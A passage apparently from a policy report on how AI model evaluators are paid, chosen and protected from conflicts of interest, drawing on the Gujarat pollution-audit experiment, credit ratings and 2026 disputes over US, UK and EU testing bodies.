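| A second team repeats some tests | p rises | False results are easier to spot |
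| Accurate reports earn a bonus | L rises | A false report forfeits the bonus |
| A regulator can withdraw a licence | L rises | The evaluator could lose all its clients |
| Fees go up | L rises | A disqualified evaluator loses more |

Because p and L are multiplied, a severe penalty has no effect if nobody checks. Disclosing a conflict of interest is not in the table because it doesn't directly change any of the terms. It does let readers discount a report, and it may raise p if it prompts someone to check more closely.

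The inequality doesn't account for the many people who stay honest even when it is against their interests. But a developer that can choose among honest evaluators may still pick one whose judgement is naturally lenient. The lenient firm then grows and its stricter rivals shrink, even though nobody has falsified anything.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test several of these reforms together in a two-year experiment (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

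Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and the plants in the study hired and paid their own auditors. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

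The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules. They randomly assigned each of the other 233 an auditor it had to use, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

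Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For fine particles in the air, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% were in that range on the repeat visits. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, probably because writing down a safe number was cheaper than measuring.

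Under the old rules, about 85% of the auditors' readings across all pollutants showed compliance, compared with 56% of the repeat readings, a false-compliance rate of 29 percentage points. The reforms cut that rate by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, because auditors still reported 39% of the reformed plants' particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat visits.

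Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the pool paid it than when the plant did, so the new scheme did not simply attract better auditors. Higher fees don't explain the result either, because doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, and the average fee had risen by only 21,000.

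About six months after the last audit, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

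Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is because honest reports changed behaviour where a bad report had consequences, and the regulator mostly penalised plants with very high readings. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they were less than 1.5 times the limit.

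### What can't be separated, and what may not carry over

Every reformed plant got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. For instance, a plant that still picked its own auditor could shop for a lenient one even with a central pool. An auditor whom nobody checked could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant.

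The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, against a falling trend. But everyone in the scheme became eligible for bonuses at the same time, so something else that happened that year could have contributed. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules if one of their readings at such a plant had recently been repeated, probably because they realised it could happen again. Both results suggest that p and L in the inequality matter, not only who pays.

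This is hard to apply to AI, mostly because of p. Two teams with the same instruments can measure the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar numbers, but an AI model has no single reading of that kind. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search, with many differently worded instructions. For most models, the published score was above the median score across these wordings. This could have happened without any dishonesty, if developers reported the wording that worked best during development. These were the developers' own scores, but a paid evaluator who wanted to please a client could also choose a favourable wording. If a repeat test gave a different result, that might not prove that anyone had lied.

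AI also has fewer examiners to assign. In Gujarat, more than 30 audit firms took part each year, and each visit took an auditor about a day. An evaluator may need weeks to learn how one developer trains and monitors its models, and only a few organisations can do this work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning examiners for more than a year at a time where a client's business takes time to learn, but that also gives examiner and client longer to become comfortable with each other. Gujarat's plants also had to let an auditor in, while AI developers mostly admit evaluators voluntarily, so a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could leave the scheme.

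The experiment also lasted only two years. The researchers note that over a longer period, the colleges that repeated the measurements might have started to collude with the auditors. The result is still the strongest available evidence that how examiners are chosen, paid and checked can change what they report, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in AI.

### Ratings, accounts and medicines

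Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. A bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency would go to another, according to Kalkar and colleagues, and many securities backed by risky mortgages got that grade. Investors relied on it and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed. This fits the inequality, but it isn't enough to show that the fees were to blame, because agencies with no stake in the outcome might also have misjudged the housing market.

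Two studies that Duflo and colleagues summarise come closer to measuring the effect of the fees. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency, both judging bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the inequality predicts when F rises. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, neither study assigned payers at random, but both held constant much of what else could explain the difference.

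Shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. If several agencies make honest errors and the bank publishes only the best grade, the published grade will on average be too high. Dave and colleagues give an approximation for the average best result of N attempts:

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

where μ is the true average and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. They mention that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and differed only by luck, the formula would put the best score about 2.6 standard deviations above the truth. It overstates the effect for so few attempts, and an exact calculation gives about two. A developer that commissioned several evaluations and published its favourite would gain in the same way, without putting pressure on anyone.

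The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and also earned millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. This is only one case, and Andersen had other consulting clients that did not turn out to be frauds. Koivula and Tlaie also write that empirical studies of auditing have found a systematic bias towards what managers want, but they don't estimate its size.

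Enron shows that a large potential loss, L, is not always enough to keep an auditor strict. Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms and did not survive the scandal, so its L was about as large as a loss can be. Its partners may have thought p was close to zero, or the people who dealt with Enron may have cared more about their own bonuses than about the firm's survival. An inequality that treats a firm as one person leaves out the second possibility.

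Medicine offers a broader comparison, because drug companies sponsor many trials of their own products. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites a Cochrane review which found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices favoured the sponsor's product more often than other studies did. Here too, nobody assigned sponsors at random, and companies may pay to test drugs they already expect to succeed. A sponsor can also get a favourable result from accurate data by comparing its drug with a weak rival or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. The danger in AI is probably closer to this than to Gujarat's invented readings, because a developer can influence an honest evaluator's findings by deciding which tests the evaluator has time to run.

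### Access, shares and job offers

An evaluator that charges nothing, such as METR, can still have a large F, because a developer can refuse it access next time. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes an implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize their future access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models without an agreement may also lose their access or face legal threats.

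METR has nonetheless criticised a company it depends on. In November 2026, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also wrote that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

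It's unclear how unwelcome the main finding was to Anthropic. It embarrassed the chief executive, who had just called for the industry to slow down, but some investors would have been pleased to read that the company was speeding up. One of the founders said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The criticism of the risk report is better evidence of independence, because Anthropic had little to gain from it.

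During that same assessment, one of the evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found this in METR's disclosures. He uses it to criticise the AEF-1 standard, whose checklist asks whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. METR could truthfully answer no. The question also misses people who have recently left a developer or finished consulting for one. A former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats an interest as relevant if it arose in the 48 months before submission.

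The prospect of a new job can influence an analyst more than any fee paid to their employer, because the analyst would benefit personally. If the job paid $500,000 a year more and the analyst expected to keep it for four years, they would have $2 million at stake. Former employees can have the opposite bias, and some leave a developer because they distrust it. Bak-Coleman shows that the standard has gaps, but he does not identify a finding that any of these people changed.

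Shares create a similar problem. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators often recruit from AI companies, whose former staff may have to wait before they can sell their shares. Until then, a damaging report on their former employer could reduce the value of those shares. A competitor's stake in an evaluator could instead encourage a harsher report. In November 2026 OpenAI announced the research company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, one of Goodfire's owners would benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI. The announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not disqualify Goodfire because of it.

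### Donors and governments have preferences too

Replacing a developer's money with a donor's changes both the direction and the strength of the pressure on an evaluator. Much philanthropic money for AI evaluation comes from people who worry about catastrophe. An evaluator that depends on them might lose future grants if it finds that a feared danger is small, so F can also be the amount it loses by honestly reporting a reassuring result. To guard against bias in either direction, Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for discovering more failures.

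Funders probably have more influence over which questions analysts ask than over the answers. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic funder, gave $200,000 to the group Apart Research for a six-month effort to evaluate AI manipulation for the EU's AI Office. The topic may well deserve the money, but funding it also kept those researchers from studying other topics for six months. Government institutes similarly specialise in the risks that match their national priorities and security expertise, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. A ministry worried about cyberattacks could receive honest reports on them for years and learn little about its citizens' dependence on chatbots.

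Unlike developers, most of these funders don't profit directly from a favorable report, which is a real advantage. Bak-Coleman doubts that this is enough when the donors also own stakes in AI companies. He asks how people would react if BP and Shell had the same ties to a charity that funded the oil industry's evaluators. His comparison is about public trust more than measured bias, but an oversight body is less useful if the public distrusts it, even if its findings are accurate.

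### When reputation is enough

Paid examiners can reasonably reply that their reports are worth buying only because people believe them. If an evaluator sold clean reports, people would soon stop believing them, and the reports would lose their value. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

A small extension of the inequality shows when this should work. Suppose an evaluator has n clients who each bring in F, and that it would lose all of them if someone caught it lying. Then L is n × F, and honesty pays if

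p > 1/n

With 50 clients, a 2% chance of exposure is enough for money alone to favour honesty. With five, which is closer to the number of leading American developers, the chance has to exceed 20%. With a single client it would have to exceed 100%, so money alone would never favour honesty. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, to protect trade secrets, the parties have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This is worrying because, if such a rule covered whole organisations and not just individual staff, each evaluator would depend on one client.

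The calculation assumes that an honest bad report loses the evaluator only one client. If other developers also prefer lenience, they may avoid a strict evaluator too, so a reputation for honesty could lose it business. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects this pressure to far outweigh the fear of losing a reputation or a licence. Weil thinks reputation works better when the customers are the people a product could hurt, as with the electrical goods that Underwriters Laboratories tests. Much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who never bought it and have no say in which evaluator the developer hires.

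The chance of exposure also varies widely between claims. If an evaluator certifies that a public chatbot will refuse to help with malware, thousands of users will try to prove it wrong within days. Reputation should be a fairly good check on that kind of report. But outsiders can't test a claim that a developer's internal monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent, and a failure might not appear for years, or ever be disclosed. In such cases, several evaluators could check one another's work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter of September, asks developers to embed more than one organisation and to let them publish where their conclusions differ, which would raise the chance of exposure without a regulator.

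Having only a few large examiners might also help, since each has a valuable reputation to protect. But Duflo and colleagues note that in the United States, reports were not reliable without a regulator's oversight even in credit rating and large-company auditing, which a few famous firms dominated.

### Has anyone measured this among AI evaluators?

No published study appears to have measured whether payment biases AI evaluators' findings. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped the funders but did not test whether evaluators who received money from developers were more lenient.

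Research on related questions doesn't show whether funding changes what analysts find. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that industry-funded AI papers mostly cite other industry-funded papers, and cite unfunded work less. Funding may therefore influence what AI researchers read and build on, but this doesn't show that it biases their results. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which evaluators came to depend on developers for revenue. In the runs where language models played the participants, one developer gained about eight percentage points of market share on average, while the share of its resources devoted to safety fell by about two points. This contradicted the hypothesis, drawn from a simpler version of the simulation, that such dependence would move customers towards developers that invest in safety. The outcome depended on how the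 researchers modelled the companies, and the simulation involved no real evaluators.

A direct test would be expensive but simple to design. A fund could assign pairs of evaluators to the same model, with the same access and number of days. The developer would pay one evaluator in each pair and decide whether to rehire it. A third team, unaware of who had paid whom, could then repeat a sample of both evaluators' tests. With so few developers and evaluators, it might take years to collect enough pairs to detect anything but a large bias.

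## Should government bodies do the analysis themselves?

A government laboratory has no paying clients, so it loses no fees by reporting a serious fault in a model, and F in the inequality p × L > F should be close to zero. A government can also order a company to hand over a model and punish it for refusing, which METR can't do. The United States, Britain and the European Union each have a body that tests frontier models, but their powers and budgets differ widely.

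### Three public bodies

The American body is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. No law establishes the center, but a House panel advanced a bill in June 2026 that would do so and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

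CAISI sees models before release only because developers agree to show them. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and testers need to know what an attacker who got past the refusals could do.

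The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which set it up in 2023. A comparison by the Associated Press implies that the institute's budget is about $80 million a year. The institute depends on developers' consent for early access to their models. It gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and funds outside groups, including METR.

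The European Commission has much stronger legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules. It can first ask a developer for documents. If these don't settle whether the company is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface, or to its source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

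The office also has a scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI providers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the office a "qualified alert". The office doesn't have to act on an alert, but it can cite one as grounds for an evaluation.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign it, which Meta declined to do, agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. With so few evaluators, a failed search could become a common excuse. The Code increases outside testing, but developers still choose and pay the evaluators.

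The EU rules have two other weaknesses. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that the office has no authority over an escape from an internal test environment. The Act's article on evaluations doesn't require the office to publish its findings.

### Which tests need a public examiner?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine existing inspection systems, eight in the United States and one in the EU. The systems range from the certification of airliners to audits of large online platforms. For each one, the researchers asked who develops the method, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

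Public bodies did more of this work where the evidence was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, the risk was poorly understood, and a failure could badly hurt people outside the company. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". Officials were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market, perhaps because there were fewer products to inspect. In aviation, the public body takes part in every stage. Private examiners test radio devices such as phones, which are numerous and seldom dangerous, under government supervision.

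They recommend that a government first ask whether a particular audit is critical, and then who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently. The government should then pick the type of auditor that fits both answers.

Stein and colleagues would have a public body, or experts it appoints, test whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. The test questions are dangerous to publish, the testers need a model without safeguards, experts disagree about how to measure the risk, and the victims would be strangers. By contrast, an ordinary audit firm under government supervision could check whether managers signed the approvals that a developer's safety policy requires. It could also run standard benchmarks that don't require access to a model's inner workings.

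The table gives their estimates for the seven industries where they counted public staff. The score averages the ratings of up to seven features of the industry and its audits, each rated from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The last column adjusts the number of staff to an AI industry with $25 billion in annual US revenue, its size in 2024.

| What the public body oversees | Average score | Public staff | Staff if scaled to AI |
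|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 2.4 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.3 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Securities | 1.5 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.4 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI, and that most of them would probably have to be technical specialists. A single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors.

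The paper acknowledges that "hundreds" is a rough judgement. The scaled figures for the three highest-scoring industries range from 100 to 2,000. The scaling also assumes that staff should grow in line with revenue, although a developer can double its sales without releasing twice as many models. AI's score could be from 1.7, below power grids, to 2.9, above nuclear plants, because people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Anyone who thinks the risks are modest could use the same method to justify a small office that supervises private auditors.

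The study also describes who inspects what but does not measure how well the inspections work. Aviation has one of the most heavily staffed public systems in the table, yet American officials certified Boeing's 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. The case studies are better evidence that governments tend to take over certain kinds of inspection than that they should do so.

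Even a low estimate is far more than CAISI can afford. If an analyst costs $300,000 a year with overheads (an assumed figure), CAISI's $10 million would pay for 33 analysts and no computing. The British budget would pay for about 267 analysts.

Designing a test and running it are separate jobs, and a government can do one without the other. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, describe four ways to get a test designed: the government does it, hires contractors, gives grants to outside groups, or leaves it to the AI companies. They propose nine criteria for choosing among the candidates, applied in a two-step process to find groups that are both capable and suitable. For example, a company may know best how to get a dangerous answer out of its own model, but its conflict of interest makes it poorly suited to decide what counts as dangerous.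 Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that designing and running a test can overlap. Testers often have to change a test when a new model behaves unexpectedly, so a government that bought a finished test would still need people who understood it.

### Powers, secrets and salaries

Legal powers make public examiners more independent as well as more thorough. Unlike METR, an examiner with a legal right of access doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. The EU's AI Office is therefore better placed to be independent than the American and British bodies, which get access by agreement and could lose it.

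The government's classified knowledge is harder for outsiders to match. Intelligence agencies know which software flaws foreign governments already exploit and which steps in making a weapon have stopped terrorists in the past. Government testers can use this knowledge without releasing it. An outside evaluator can measure whether a model answers difficult biology questions, but may not know which answers would help an attacker most.

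Government bodies' main practical difficulty is hiring. METR sets its own salaries and still can't find enough researchers, while the general US civil service pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year. A government can create exceptions, as it does for some doctors, but each one needs political support. Governments are also slow to buy services. Stein and colleagues rate public bodies' resources as inflexible, and list slow tendering as a weakness even of government-appointed outside auditors. If a developer allows only a few days for a test, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, an institute can't spend months tendering for a specialist. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts under contracts agreed in advance, so that an institute can call on them at short notice.

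Money could solve most of these problems, but it would not stop political leaders from choosing what an institute studies or from keeping the results secret. The American experience of 2026 shows that both are risks.

### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April, the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign just days into the job. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The next director, Chris Fall, left after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director then took over temporarily, and in November CAISI still had no permanent head.

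In May the Commerce Department took down the announcement of CAISI's new testing agreements less than a week after posting it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that the White House had ordered the removal. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order.

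President Trump had signed that order on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified process to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

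The review was therefore narrow, and would not cover a model with worrying knowledge of biology but ordinary hacking skills. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the review could miss important models if developers decline to take part.

The administration finished the detailed framework by early August but did not publish it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even reveal that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The public has only OpenAI's word on whether the government found anything wrong with Astra.

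The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies to obtain the framework. A White House spokesperson argued that the tests could involve classified information and that the government doesn't have to broadcast even unclassified material, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. The two sides reached an agreement in September. In November the Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

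Meanwhile, the government was using its power over the companies. It made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials. Five Democratic senators called this a "black-box" process that could push customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Two think tanks that seldom agree both concluded that the voluntary review was really a licensing system: the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The restrictions may have been wise, but without the test results, outsiders can't tell whether the government was responding to a danger or a political quarrel.

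Some secrecy is easy to justify, since details of how a model breaks into a bank's network would help criminals. But officials could publish the definition of a covered model, the general criteria and the list of participants without revealing how to carry out an attack, as Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues.

CAISI still published some of its work. On July 17, NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist attempts to hijack it or get around its safeguards better than the other downloadable Chinese models it had tested. It also warned that users who run such a model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards. A public institute should publish findings like these. But CAISI had already tested unreleased models from American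 companies, and in the summer of 2026 the public could read its report on a Chinese rival but not its conclusions about the American models.

That selection may partly reflect confidentiality agreements with American developers. It also fits CAISI's mission, which includes helping the United States dominate international AI standards and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An examiner with those duties has a reason to publicize faults in foreign models more readily than faults in domestic ones, even if every test is accurate.

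Two former government officials told the Associated Press that, by November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result, but secrecy would make this very hard to detect. In the inequality, secrecy lowers p, and F is not zero after all, because a director can lose the job.

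OpenAI and others wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. The company may value a credible government test, or it may prefer civilian scientists it already knows to security officials who could delay its products. Either way, CAISI's troubles in 2026 came mainly from the White House. This is also only one case, from one country under one president, and a body with firmer legal protection might have fared better.

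### Protecting a public body from its government

A legal duty to publish is only a partial remedy, as the case of another American testing office shows. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work, and the law requires the office to put its annual reports online. In 2026 it moved them, including some that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department card. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together America's military weaknesses from the reports. By then the defense secretary had ordered cuts that removed about 74% of the office's staff and nearly 80% of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

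Legislators could write a stronger law by anticipating attempts to evade it. The law could set a deadline for each report and require that the legislature receive a copy, which it could publish if the agency did not. Officials could move dangerous details to a classified annex, but would have to justify each removal to a reviewer outside the agency. The senators who complained about the AI framework likewise asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. The law could also let citizens sue, although Protect Democracy's case shows how long an agency can resist.

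The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, has protections that an AI body could copy. Its five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law, the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If the director of CAISI had had the same protection, the White House could not lawfully have dismissed them over a feud with a company. But this protection depends on the courts' willingness to enforce it. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown had to go to court to contest it.

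Budgets need protection too, since a government that can't dismiss an examiner can still cut the office's funding. The NTSB must send Congress a copy of its budget request at the same time it sends the request to the White House, so legislators can see what the president wants to cut. A budget approved for several years would also help an AI institute offer researchers secure jobs and promise to repeat its tests. Legislators could still cancel the money, but they would have to do it openly. But a fixed budget may fall short if computing costs rise quickly, so the institute would need a way to ask for more.

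The NTSB is also separate from the regulator. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, partly because investigators may have to criticize the department's aviation regulator. Officials who approved a faulty aircraft have a reason to blame the pilot. The NTSB can't fine an airline or ground a plane. It publishes findings and recommendations, and the department has 90 days to respond to recommendations addressed to it. Manufacturers' engineers can help with an investigation because they know the machinery, but the board writes the conclusions. A body investigating AI incidents could likewise have developers' engineers explain a model's logs without letting them edit the report.

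The EU has combined the two roles in its AI Office. If the office examined a model, took no action and later had to investigate an accident the model caused, it would be judging its own decision. A separate investigator would remove that conflict, but it would compete with the AI Office for the same few specialists. It also couldn't replace testing before release, because a body modelled on the NTSB starts work mainly after something has gone wrong. A country with enough specialists could have one body to test models and another to investigate failures, including failures of the tests.

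A public institute's independence from industry depends mostly on its rules for staff. It could ban them from owning shares in AI developers and from discussing jobs with a company they are examining, and it could make them wait before joining one. These rules would have covered the METR evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job, but they would deter more applicants in government, where salaries are already lower. An analyst who must give up shares, accept less pay and then wait a year for a better-paid job may never apply, so an institute that wants strict rules will probably have to offer higher salaries.

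## How can countries without frontier developers get analysis they can trust?

The American, British and European bodies that test frontier models answer to their own governments. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the US share of computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the models their citizens use. They can rely on what foreign institutes choose to publish, or work together to assess the models themselves.

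### Why countries leave the work to others

Published findings cross borders freely, so governments face the same free-rider problem as companies. Portugal can read a British study of AI hacking without helping to pay for it. Blomquist and colleagues add that a state may also hold back from spending on safety because it fears its rivals will spend their money on offensive AI or economic advantage instead. All of these states would be better off if they all invested in safety, but each is afraid to go first.

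A state that benefits enough may still pay for a study alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing whether a model can run phishing scams in English costs $20 million and is worth $30 million to the United States. The US pays, and everyone else reads the results for free. Repeating the test in Swahili would cost another $2 million. It would be worth almost nothing to the US but $1.5 million each to Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. The test would be worth a total of $4.5 million to the three countries, but any one that paid for it alone would lose $500,000. This leaves a gap in research on questions that matter mostly to countries without developers.

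How countries should divide the work depends on the problem. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, everyone can copy it, so it makes sense to concentrate money on the best teams. Monitoring is more like disease control, where an outbreak one country misses can spread to the rest. Blomquist and colleagues therefore want basic safety monitoring wherever companies develop or deploy AI. If a rich country paid for an incident-reporting office in a poor one, it would partly be protecting itself.

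### Where the public-good frame misleads

Blomquist and colleagues compare AI safety with clean air and a stable climate. The comparison explains why states spend too little on safety but suggests that everyone receives the same good. Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, said in November 2026 that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. An accurate finding that a model refuses dangerous requests in English may not hold for a user in Mombasa who writes in Swahili.

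Sharing is also harder than the public-good frame suggests. A tool that shows how a model reaches its answers can help people supervise the model and build a stronger one, so states may keep such tools to themselves even if sharing them would make everyone safer.

Poorer countries may also be suspicious because they see safety requirements as a way to slow their development, as many did in climate negotiations. Those talks produced the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries share a duty but don't carry equal burdens. Under the same principle, the countries where frontier developers are based would pay for most AI risk analysis, but countries that provide most of the funding usually expect to choose which questions are studied.

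### Designing a test and running it

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, researchers from Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and the Centre for AI Security and Access examine what happens when one party designs a test and another controls the means to run it. Their framework has four dimensions:

- **Power** has two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, funding and access to models.
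- **Access** covers the terms on which an evaluator can use these resources, including how long they last.
- **Adequacy** means that the test is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the AI.
- **Independence** is the ability to choose what to test, publish the results and repeat the work without anyone else's approval.

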